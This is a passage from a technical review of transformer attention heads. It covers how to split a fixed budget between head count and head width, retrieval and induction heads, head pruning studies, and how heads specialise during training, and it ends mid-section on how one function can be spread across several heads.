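Training the same model with a fixed budget split several ways between head count and head width directly tests which split trains best. Proofs only set limits on what a layer can compute. In tests on short texts, heads of 32 to 64 dimensions have mostly done best. In the most thorough test on long texts, heads of 512 dimensions, the widest tested, did best.

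### Sweeps from one head to 128

Vaswani and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2017 with their English-to-German translation model.

| Heads × head dimension | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 × 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 × 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 × 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 × 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

Only the single-head model did much worse than the others. It scored 0.9 BLEU below the best splits; by comparison, cutting the encoder and decoder from six layers to four lowered the score by 0.5. Perplexity varied by about 2 percent between 4 and 32 heads.

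"Attention Is All You Need" separately tests narrower queries and keys in the eight-head model, keeping the values at 64 dimensions. Perplexity rose from 4.92 to 5.01 with 32-dimensional keys and to 5.16 with 16-dimensional keys. The 32-head model also has 16-dimensional keys, but its perplexity was 5.01. More heads therefore seem to partly offset the harm from narrow keys, although the 32-head model also has four times as many key dimensions in total and about 7 million more parameters than the eight-head model with keys of the same width.

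Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SAS*, ran a similar sweep on a language model of width 768, trained on scientific papers in passages of 512 tokens. With the standard 12 heads, the model has 125 million parameters. Perplexity fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12, then gradually rose as they increased the count to 96, where each head has eight dimensions. The best head dimension was again 64. Other training settings, such as the learning rate, may favour 12 heads because people have tuned them for this design with 12.

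*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* varies the number of heads in a larger model, with about 330 million parameters and a width of 1,024. The sweep runs from 4 to 128 heads, so the head dimension falls from 256 to 8. Training took only 1,000 steps of 16 examples each, or about one pass through 15,000 instruction examples chosen for logic and code, with two random seeds. This is far too little text to train a model of that size properly, so the sweep is weak evidence about the best split in a fully trained model. The paper recommends starting with relatively few heads and searching nearby, because very narrow heads can hurt performance even on simple tasks.

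#### A task that favours 32 narrow heads

The same work includes a toy task for which theory predicts the best split. Each token is a list of eight random numbers, and a one-layer model with a total head width of 256 has to output the sum of the previous four tokens.

In the theoretical construction, the heads ignore what the tokens contain. Each head's attention fades with distance at its own rate, and a group of heads with different rates can together isolate the token at one particular distance. With H_m heads of dimension d assigned to the token m places back, and d no larger than 8, the error bound for that token is

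√(1 − d / 8) + 1.3 e^(0.02m) / H_m

apart from a term that does not depend on the split. The square root measures what a head loses when it has fewer dimensions than the token, and it disappears at d = 8. The other part shrinks as the group gets more heads.

Each of the four groups has 64 dimensions to divide among its heads. With eight heads of dimension 8 per group, the four bounds add up to about 0.68. With four heads of dimension 16, the total is 1.37 because the extra dimensions carry nothing. With 16 heads of dimension 4, it is 3.17. The best split is therefore 32 heads of dimension 8 in total, and the trained models also did best with this split.

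### Image models with and without softmax

Bolya, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Hydra Attention*, varied the head count in DeiT-B, an image classifier with a width of 768. With ordinary softmax attention, accuracy fell sharply once a layer had more than 12 heads, which left each head with fewer than 64 dimensions. They could not go beyond 96 heads because the model ran out of memory.

They then replaced the softmax with linear attention, which uses the similarity between a query and a key directly as the weight. These weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Accuracy stayed about level up to 768 heads, where each head is one number wide.

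A large head count is therefore not harmful in itself. The drop seems to come from combining narrow heads with a softmax. When each key is a single number, a softmax head can give the most weight only to the largest or the smallest key, as in the earlier example with three tokens.

But the 768-head layer does a different job from ordinary attention. In head h, token j contributes

q_i^h k_j^h v_j^h

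to token i. The layer can add up k_j^h v_j^h over all tokens first and then multiply the total by each reader's query. One token can still send updates in up to 768 directions, but every reader draws on the same summary of the whole image, so no reader can pick out a single token. This may be enough to classify a photograph, but a model that has to copy one name from a long document needs more exact selection.

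### Wider heads and retrieval from long texts

In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained language models of 0.6 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. They used 100 billion tokens in passages of 4,096 tokens, then 8 billion in passages of 262,144. They also fine-tuned the larger models on 1 billion tokens of long-document tasks and short chats.

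Three of every four attention layers in these models attend only to the latest 512 tokens. Tokui and colleagues kept the heads in those layers at dimension 256 and changed the split between head count and head width only in the remaining layers, which attend to the whole text. Four query heads share each KV head, so the parameters, computation and KV cache stay essentially the same for every split.

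They tested retrieval with RULER, a set of 13 tasks, most of which ask for facts hidden in a long text. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over seven text lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. The smaller models' scores are also averaged over three training runs.

| Head dimension | Query heads (0.6B / 3B) | 0.6B, after long-text training | 3B, after long-text training | 3B, after fine-tuning |
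|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 / 32 | 31.25 | 35.93 | 48.28 |
| 256 | 8 / 16 | 35.46 | 36.72 | 51.81 |
| 512 | 4 / 8 | 41.21 | 50.93 | 58.49 |

The widest heads had the highest average score at every text length in all three settings, though they did not score highest on every task. All the models did badly at 262,144 tokens. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 23.88 at that length with heads of dimension 512 and 14.60 with heads of dimension 128.

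The 15-point lead at 3 billion parameters comes from a single training run per split, and scores can vary widely between runs. The three smaller models with heads of dimension 128 scored 25.50, 28.19 and 40.07, a range almost as large as that lead. The best of them beat the weakest smaller model with heads of dimension 512, which scored 35.58. On average, the smaller models with the widest heads led by 10 points, less than twice the standard error of about 5.6. The results at either size are inconclusive alone, but the three splits rank in the same order at both sizes, so wider heads likely have a real advantage.

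The models differed little on short texts. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the fine-tuned models averaged 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5 percent, in order from the narrowest heads to the widest. The middle model's lower average comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, and without it the averages are 51.3, 51.4 and 52.1. The differences may be small partly because the layers with a 512-token window, which can handle most of a short question, were identical in all the models.

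The splits also differ in the share of each head that encodes position. Every full-attention head rotates 64 of its query and key dimensions to mark position, whatever its width, so a head of dimension 128 has 64 unrotated dimensions and a head of dimension 512 has 448. Across a whole layer of the smaller model, wider heads raise the number of unrotated dimensions from 1,024 to 1,792. Part of the advantage of wide heads could come from these extra dimensions, which can match content regardless of position.

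#### Wide keys helped, wide values alone did not

Two more models with 0.6 billion parameters have keys and values of different widths. They are slightly larger than the others but match each other in head count, number of parameters and cache size.

| Query and key dimension | Value dimension | Query heads | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 16 | 31.25 |
| 128 | 512 | 8 | 31.28 |
| 256 | 256 | 8 | 35.46 |
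| 512 | 128 | 8 | 37.78 |
| 512 | 512 | 4 | 41.21 |

Wide queries and keys beat wide values by 6.5 points. With narrow keys, making the values four times as wide brought no gain over the ordinary narrow split, although this also halved the number of heads. One would expect this if narrow heads often fail to find the right passage, because a wider value doesn't help a head that attends to the wrong tokens.

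The result supports the argument of Bhojanapalli and colleagues that narrow heads are poor at selecting tokens. It is harder to reconcile with Yao and Wang's view that selecting tokens takes far fewer dimensions than transferring their content. With wide keys, widening the values too seemed to add another 3.4 points, even with half as many heads, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

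#### Similar numbers of retrieval heads

Tokui and colleagues also counted retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage far back in the text and help copy it. The counts below are averages over the three runs of the smaller models after long-text training.

| Head dimension | Heads in full-attention layers | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% |
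| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% |

Models with four times as many heads did not have many more retrieval heads. Because the heads differ in width, the retrieval heads have about 900 query dimensions in total at head dimension 128 and about 3,240 at 512. Tokui and colleagues suggest that the larger share of parameters at dimension 512 makes retrieval more accurate. Most of the retrieval heads were already present before long-text training, when their average numbers were 4.0, 8.3 and 5.0.

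In individual runs, however, having more retrieval heads did not go with a higher score. At dimension 128, a run with nine retrieval heads scored 25.50, while one with six scored 40.07. The best run, at dimension 512, scored 47.28 with only four. If retrieval heads explain the advantage of wide heads, it must be because each one works better, not because there are more of them.

#### Training with frozen attention matrices

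Wide heads might do better because their own matrices learn more from long texts. To test this, Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training of the smaller models with W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O frozen in every attention layer. The other 83 percent of the parameters, mainly the token vectors and feed-forward layers, could still change.

| Head dimension | Before long-text training | Attention matrices frozen | All parameters trained |
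|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.07 | 29.06 | 31.25 |
| 256 | 29.64 | 33.61 | 35.46 |
| 512 | 31.54 | 38.89 | 41.21 |

The scores before long-text training include a correction for length, which multiplies each query by a factor that grows slowly with position and reaches about 1.5 at the end of the longest texts. This keeps attention concentrated as the number of tokens grows. Without the correction, the average scores were between about 18 and 24.

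Before long-text training, the widest heads led the narrowest by only 2.5 points. Training with frozen attention matrices increased the lead to almost 10 points, and training those matrices as well added about two points at every width. The advantage therefore does not depend on training the attention matrices further. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs. At dimension 128, frozen training changed the three scores by −5.1, +7.1 and −2.0 points.

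Tokui and colleagues suggest that the rest of the model adapts better when the heads are wide. A frozen head still responds to changes in its inputs. Its key matrix maps the 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream to 128 numbers in a narrow head and 512 in a wide one, so earlier layers may have more ways to influence which tokens a wide head attends to. They did not test this mechanism directly.

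The researchers checked whether wider heads concentrate their attention more, which might explain the differences in scores. After long-text training, heads of dimension 128 spread their attention over more tokens than the others, which fits their lower scores. But heads of dimension 256 and 512 concentrated their attention about equally, so concentration cannot explain the gap between their scores.

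#### A counterexample with exact matching

Wider heads do not improve retrieval in every kind of attention. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tests a design based on exact matches between queries and keys, with head dimensions of 8, 16, 32 and 64 at a fixed total width. Models with heads of dimension 64 had a higher loss than those with the best narrower heads, although the gap shrank as the models grew. At 309 million parameters, they were also less accurate at finding one hidden fact in a long text. The paper's main models still use dimension 64 because fewer heads make training and inference faster.

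With exact matching, each added dimension is another place where a query and key can differ, so extra width may have a different effect than it does under softmax, where a close match is enough.

### Ten heads against 32 of the same width

Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, looked for a way to choose the head count before training. They proposed that a layer needs about as many heads as there are independent directions in which token vectors vary. They estimated this number at 9.2 for DistilBERT, a small pretrained encoder, and compared 10 heads with 32 in a four-layer model of width 128.

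Averaged over ten random seeds, accuracy on a sentiment task was 82.13 percent with 10 heads and 81.95 percent with 32. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was 70.47 and 70.37 percent. In statistical tests, the two head counts were equivalent to within one percentage point on both tasks. Training with 10 heads from the start also gave slightly better results than training with 32, removing 22 from each layer and fine-tuning the rest. The pruned model reached 81.50 percent on the sentiment task.

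Every head had 16 dimensions, so the 10-head model had 69 percent fewer attention parameters than the 32-head model. The result shows that the extra 22 heads were unnecessary here, but not whether 10 wider heads would beat 32 narrow ones at the same total width. The sentence-pair task is also a weak test, because a model that always gives the more common answer scores 68.4 percent.

The link to the number of independent directions is even weaker. The estimate ranged from 34 to about 5 depending on one setting of the method, although Boya and colleagues had a rule for choosing that setting. They also chose 10 heads using an earlier, faulty version of the estimate, and the corrected version happened to give a similar number. Since they tested only two head counts, four or six heads might have worked just as well.

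### Why the best split differs

| Fixed-budget test | Total width (H × d) | Best heads × dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2017 | 512 | 8 × 64 and 16 × 32 |
| Next-token prediction, 125M parameters | 768 | 12 × 64 |
| Sum of the last four tokens | 256 | 32 × 8 |
| Long-text retrieval, 0.6B parameters | 2,048 | 4 × 512 |
| Long-text retrieval, 3B parameters | 4,096 | 8 × 512 |

Across the language tests, the best head width varies much more than the best number of heads. The best 3-billion-parameter model for retrieval has eight heads in each full-attention layer, as many as the base translation model of 2017, but each of its heads is as wide as all eight of the older model's heads combined. With a larger total width, a designer can make the heads wide and still have several. The retrieval experiments did not test layers with only one head, so they do not contradict the poor result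 for one head in 2017.

The tasks also differ in how much head width they need. The four-token sum requires no selection by content, and each token has only eight numbers to copy, so width beyond eight dimensions is wasted. A retrieval task may require a head to distinguish one passage from thousands of similar ones, which narrow queries and keys do badly. Longer texts contain more near matches and should make this harder. But in the experiments by Tokui and colleagues, the widest heads already did best at 4,096 tokens, so text length cannot be the only reason for their advantage.

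The studies also measure success differently. Loss and perplexity average over all tokens, and a model can predict most tokens from the words just before them. At 3 billion parameters, the loss after long-text training was 1.677 with the narrowest heads and 1.665 with the widest, a small difference compared with the 15-point gap in retrieval. At 0.6 billion parameters, heads of dimension 512 had the best retrieval, although heads of dimension 256 had the lowest average loss. Freezing the attention matrices lowered the average loss at every width but made retrieval worse. A sweep that measures only perplexity, like the one by Zheng and colleagues, could therefore miss a large effect on retrieval.

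Small differences can also come from the training settings. In an early version of their sentence-pair test, Boya and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for 10 heads. It disappeared when they changed the settings so that both models overfitted equally.

Tokui and colleagues point out that most families of open models keep the head dimension fixed and add heads as the models grow. Their results suggest that, for long-text retrieval, a larger model should use at least some of its extra width to make the heads wider. They stopped at 512 dimensions per head because wider heads would need more efficient attention software, so the best width for retrieval could be higher.

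## What trained heads do, and what is lost when they are removed

To learn what a single head contributes, researchers record which tokens it attends to in a trained model, examine what it copies from them, or switch it off and measure how much worse the model performs. They use these methods because comparing whole models reveals little about individual heads. Attention weights are the easiest to record, but they show only which tokens a head reads from. Two heads that attend to the same tokens can write different updates, because each has its own OV map.

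### Grammar, position and rare words

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base (12 layers of 12 heads). For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, then compared these predictions with the annotations on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. Their baseline always picked the word at whichever fixed distance worked best.

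| Link between words | Best head, percent correct | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifier to noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No head did well on grammar as a whole, but some were very accurate on a single grammatical relation. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for matching the mentions' main words and 69 percent for a system of hand-written rules.

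The best head for direct objects and the best head for subjects are both in layer 8, and in both the dependent word attends to the verb. In "Maria lost her keys", "keys" would attend to "lost" mainly through one head, and "Maria" would attend to it, less reliably, through the other. The case for many heads needs this arrangement, in which different tokens attend to the same source token through different heads. But Clark and colleagues studied only attention weights, so their results don't show whether the two heads copy different content from the verb.

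Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. In the direct-object head, non-nouns mostly attend to this token. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention it receives barely affect the model's output. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply, much as "lost" could put its spare attention on a token with a zero value in the "Maria" example.

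Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar roles in translation models whose encoders have six layers of eight heads. Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 percent of the time. Syntactic heads link words in a particular grammatical relation clearly more accurately than a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance. In an English-to-Russian model, for example, the best head linked verbs to their objects with 78 percent accuracy, against 41 percent for the baseline.

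One head in the first layer attends to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it attended most to the rarest token in 66 percent of the sentences that contained a fairly uncommon token.

The training text seems to influence these roles. The best head for linking verbs to their subjects reached 77 percent in the subtitle model but only 45 percent in a model trained on a standard translation collection. Voita and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from grammatical person. In the standard collection, 91 percent of subjects are in the third person, while subtitles have many more subjects like "I" and "you", so the right verb form depends on the subject more often.

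### Induction heads

Some tasks require heads in different layers to work together. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley", with the surname as one token, and later "Mrs" again.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
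2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Mrs". Its key matrix reads the record of the preceding token, so the query matches the key of "Dursley".
3. The induction head's OV map copies the identity of "Dursley" to the second "Mrs", in a form that raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The previous-token head and the induction head both copy a token's identity. A later head uses the previous-token head's copy in its keys, while the induction head's copy affects the prediction. An induction head's OV map has mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that attending to a token raises that token's score.

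Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, because the rule does not depend on which tokens are involved. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that token more likely. Following the rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter", and the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there once it had induction heads.

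In models with at least two layers, these heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. The loss on the 500th token went from less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th to about 0.4 below it. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the improvement. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models improved too.

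The timing could have another cause, since other mechanisms that combine layers may form in the same period. Removing heads gives stronger evidence, and in small models without feed-forward layers it showed that almost all of the benefit from earlier text came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the measured benefit, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2-large, where other heads apparently do much the same thing.

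#### The same attention pattern with different output

A head's attention pattern is not enough to identify what the head does. Olsson and colleagues scored two heads from a 13-billion-parameter model on how reliably each attends to the token that should come next and how strongly its output promotes that token. A head that copies text literally scored 0.75 for attention and 0.89 for promotion, while a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 and 0.20.

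When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word. Its output often does not directly raise the probability of the correct translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process it further. The two heads have similar attention patterns on repeated random text, but they write very different updates.

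### Retrieval heads

Tokui and colleagues counted the retrieval heads in their models using a method from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Wu, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating that sentence.

When the model generates a token of the hidden sentence, a head counts as retrieving it if the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it retrieves. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of up to 50,000 tokens, and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

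In models from four families, about 3 to 6 percent of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Versions of a model given extra training on long texts or chats used largely the same retrieval heads as the original.

The score shows that a head attended to the right token when the model produced it, but another head may have supplied the token. Wu and colleagues therefore disabled heads. When they disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest retrieval heads were disabled, the models often recalled part of the sentence, and when more were disabled, they tended to invent an answer.

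Disabling retrieval heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks, reducing one model's F1 on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 percent. It hardly affected exam and maths questions when the model answered directly, but it caused large losses when the model wrote out its reasoning first, probably because each step has to refer back to the question and earlier steps. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a task-specific head as one whose removal hurts one task but has little effect on unrelated ones, so retrieval heads only partly fit the definition.

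#### Systems that keep the full cache for a few heads

Several 2026 systems use this division of labour. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) place the same passage at both ends of a long document and measure each query head's attention from the later copy to the earlier one. The 15 percent of heads with the highest scores keep access to the whole text, while the others use only the first four tokens and the latest 8,192. They report almost no loss of accuracy after training the whole model for about 600 more steps.

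RazorAttention, an earlier method, uses the same idea without retraining. In the comparison, it also gave 15 percent of heads the full cache. Its average on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, was 52.98, against 53.80 for the original model. On MuSiQue, where a question requires facts from several passages, its score fell from 38.30 to 29.15. Most long-text tasks seem to need little from the distant tokens that the other heads lose, but some depend on them, at least without retraining.

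*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses even fewer heads, 16 of the 1,024 query heads in Llama-3.1-8B, selected by how much attention the words of a question give to its answer. The system stores only compressed keys for these heads, which take 290 times less memory than the full KV cache. For each question, it uses the heads to select about 2,000 tokens, which the model then rereads.

In texts of 128,000 tokens, the chosen tokens included the answer for 80.9 percent of questions, against 69.3 percent for BM25, a standard keyword search method. The system stores no values, so these results show that the heads are good at finding text. Their output matters only when the model itself uses them. When Ma and colleagues disabled these heads in the model, its performance on long texts fell far more than when they disabled random heads from the same layers.

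*HydraHead* (2026), by Tan, Chen and colleagues, keeps ordinary attention for the heads most important to retrieval and gives the others linear attention, whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. Tan and colleagues choose the heads by replacing a head's output with the one it gives on an altered text and measuring how the answer changes. Within a layer, only a few heads mattered much for retrieval. With seven linear heads for each ordinary one, the model matched a design that used three linear layers for each ordinary layer.

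Most heads in these systems still attend to nearby text and produce output, and lose only exact access to distant tokens. The results are therefore not evidence that 85 or 98 percent of heads are useless.

### Removing one head, or all but one

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested the effect of removing heads from two trained models. One was an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer, and the other was a 12-head BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed a head by setting its output to zero, without retraining the rest of the model.

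The translation model's encoder has 96 heads. Removing them one at a time changed the BLEU score significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose. Removing all but the best head in one layer at a time, with the other layers left intact, caused no statistically significant loss in any layer of BERT. In most layers of the translation model the change was small, but in the last layer where the decoder attends to the source sentence, BLEU fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

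Despite these results, the rest of the heads may still contribute to predictions. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of the correct verb, and adding 2 is enough for the model to predict it. Removing either head alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so each looks useless when tested separately, but removing both changes it. Olsson and colleagues warn about a related effect, in which normalisation later in the model can rescale what remains and hide the loss of one of two similar heads.

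The one-head-per-layer test also favors the remaining head, because Michel and colleagues reported the best of 12 or 16 choices for each layer and kept every head in the other layers.

### Removing many heads together

To test the effect of removing heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how much a small change in each head's contribution would change the loss. They removed heads in steps of 10 percent, starting with the least important. Removing about 20 percent of the translation model's heads, or about 40 percent of BERT's, caused no noticeable drop in performance. Performance fell sharply beyond that, so neither model could work well with only one head in every layer without retraining.

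The attention layers that connect the decoder to the source text were the most sensitive to losing heads. Removing more than 60 percent of their heads ruined the translations, while removing 80 percent from the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention still left BLEU at around 30.

Larger models can also lose many heads, though the effect depends on the task. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) tested OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. About 70 percent of its heads could be removed with little loss in performance, and the important heads overlapped substantially between tasks.

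*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by SHAP values, which estimate how much each head helps or hurts a prediction. Zeroing a few heads at the extremes of the ranking gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions on one task, but zeroing hundreds made all the correct predictions wrong. In a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy collapsed after removing 200 heads with positive scores or 100 with negative scores on one task, and about twice as many on another. Removing heads at random caused a more gradual decline.

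### Pruning a trained model and training a smaller one

Voita and colleagues removed far more heads than Michel and colleagues did, partly because they let the rest of the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. By the end, almost every gate was either fully open or fully closed.

Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English-to-Russian model lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, the model stayed within 0.25 BLEU of its original score with only four encoder heads, which left at least two of the encoder's six layers with no heads at all. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer, some heads performed more than one role. For example, one positional head also began to attend along a grammatical relation.

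They also applied gates to all 144 heads in the encoder and decoder, then trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models.

| Heads left (of 144) | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

With 26 heads, the pruned model lost 0.7 BLEU, while a model with the same structure trained from scratch lost 1.2. The smaller design can therefore perform better than it did when trained from scratch. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few of them. Extra training could also explain part of the pruned models' lead, since they began from a fully trained model.

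Boya and colleagues found the reverse in a much smaller model, where training with 10 heads slightly beat pruning from 32. Starting with spare heads is therefore not always better. These pruning results also don't show how to divide a fixed budget among heads, because the remaining heads keep their width and the total width shrinks.

Removing one head shows whether the trained model depends on it when all the others are present. Removing many heads, with or without retraining afterward, shows how much of the trained model a task requires. Training a model with fewer heads from the start shows what the smaller design can learn. A head that is unnecessary in the finished model may still have helped the model reach a good solution during training.

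A head that seems removable may also be defective rather than surplus. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) studied BLOOM models, in which each head lowers attention scores at a different rate as the distance between tokens grows. Heads with the steepest rates tended to give most of their attention to the first token. Ordinary pruning would treat these heads as redundant, but retraining them restored useful attention and improved the model's behaviour.

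### Why importance rankings disagree

Which heads are removed first depends on how researchers measure importance. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) removed all but 10 percent of BERT's heads and tested the model on the same sentence-comparison task that Michel and colleagues used. Accuracy was about 60 percent when the remaining heads were chosen by one measure and about 40 percent when they were chosen by another, which is close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

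The measured loss also depends on how a head is removed. Setting its output to zero can give later layers inputs they never received in training. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that replacing the output with its average reduces this risk. The average still supplies whatever the head contributes to every input, so this method doesn't measure the loss of that contribution, while zeroing does.

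A head's importance also varies with the data. When Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on text from a different domain, the effects had a correlation above 0.5 with the original ones. The most important heads tended to be the same, but with a correlation of that size, many others could have changed rank.

Different rankings can still reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the connections responsible for copying a repeated sequence. Separate searches on common and rare tokens found different sets of connections, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99 percent of the sets' performance, so the searches had found different parts of the same mechanism.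 The same tests did detect a difference on an artificial task where two rules used different parts of the model.

### How heads come to differ during training

Heads start with random weights and take time to develop unequal roles. Michel and colleagues found that after a small German-to-English model had made one or two passes through the data, its performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90 percent of its BLEU score with up to 40 percent of its heads removed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked heads that help Pythia models identify which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. After about 1,000 training steps, removing these heads began to have a larger effect than removing others.

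Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, derive a similar sequence in a simplified model. Each text contains one relevant token among tokens of pure noise, and the layer must output that token. The relevant token carries a signal made from a few hidden directions, whose strengths can vary from text to text. Each head learns one vector k_h and scores token j as

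x_j · k_h

After the softmax, the layer averages the outputs of all its heads.

At first all heads learn the average signal, so they remain alike. This takes a number of examples proportional to the model width D. The heads separate only after roughly D log D examples, because near the starting point almost nothing pushes them in different directions. Small random differences then grow, and the heads learn the directions that vary most before the weaker ones. With ordinary softmax, a head usually learns a mixture of directions instead of one of its own.

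Extra heads can also do harm in this model. If the signal sometimes points one way and sometimes the opposite way, a separate head can learn to find it in each case. But the weights of the head that doesn't match the current text must still sum to one, so that head adds noise to the average, and the error can't reach zero with ordinary softmax. A modified softmax that lets a head's weights sum to less than one can remove the error when the signal is strong.

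A real head can also limit its effect by attending to a token that adds little to the update, as BERT's heads seem to do with the separator. The simplified model has no value or output matrices, so every head copies tokens unchanged. The model explains how heads come to read from different places, but not how they come to send different content from the same token. Sagitova and colleagues also point out that in a related model of learning from examples in the prompt, redundant heads eventually do no harm.

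In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) varied the number of heads in small language models under a fixed budget. Attention and feed-forward layers in their design write to separate streams. Here, the value and output steps of attention could mix the heads' parts of a vector only through scalar weights, while the queries, keys and feed-forward layers could mix them freely. They measured specialisation as one minus the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns, so identical patterns score 0 and patterns with no overlap score 1. Entropy is lower when attention is concentrated on fewer tokens.

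| Heads | Specialisation | Entropy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

As the number of heads grew from 4 to 16, their attention patterns became much more distinct, but the loss improved by only 2 percent. Even that improvement is uncertain, because Kerce and Fox elsewhere report a loss of 2.48 for what appears to be almost the same six-head model. The gap between the two reported losses is six times as large as the improvement.

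The specialisation score also partly measures concentration, because narrow attention patterns overlap less even when heads choose their tokens at random. It leaves out the OV maps, so two heads that both attend to "Maria" would score 0 even if they send different updates, with one copying number and the other gender.

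## Evidence that one function is often spread over several heads

The training loss depends on a layer's heads only through the sum of their updates, so the model predicts text equally well however a function is divided among the heads, as long as the sum is the same. A single head therefore may not be a meaningful unit of the model's computation, although researchers assume it is when they switch off heads individually.

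### Different divisions, same sum

Suppose two heads give "Maria" the same attention weight. The token attending to "Maria" gets the same update whether one head copies 80 percent of the number feature and the other 20 percent, or each copies half.

Heads with different attention weights can also share functions. In the earlier example, one head copied Maria's grammatical number and the other copied her gender. The table compares this with an arrangement in which both heads copy a mixture of the two.

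| Arrangement | Head 1 copies | Head 2 copies | Weights at "office" | Weights at "lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Mixed jobs | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

With mixed jobs, "office" receives

0.7 × (1.5, −0.5) + 0.3 × (−0.5, 1.5) = (0.9, 0.1)

which is exactly what it receives with separate jobs. "Lost" receives (0.1, 0.9) in both cases, so later layers get identical vectors.

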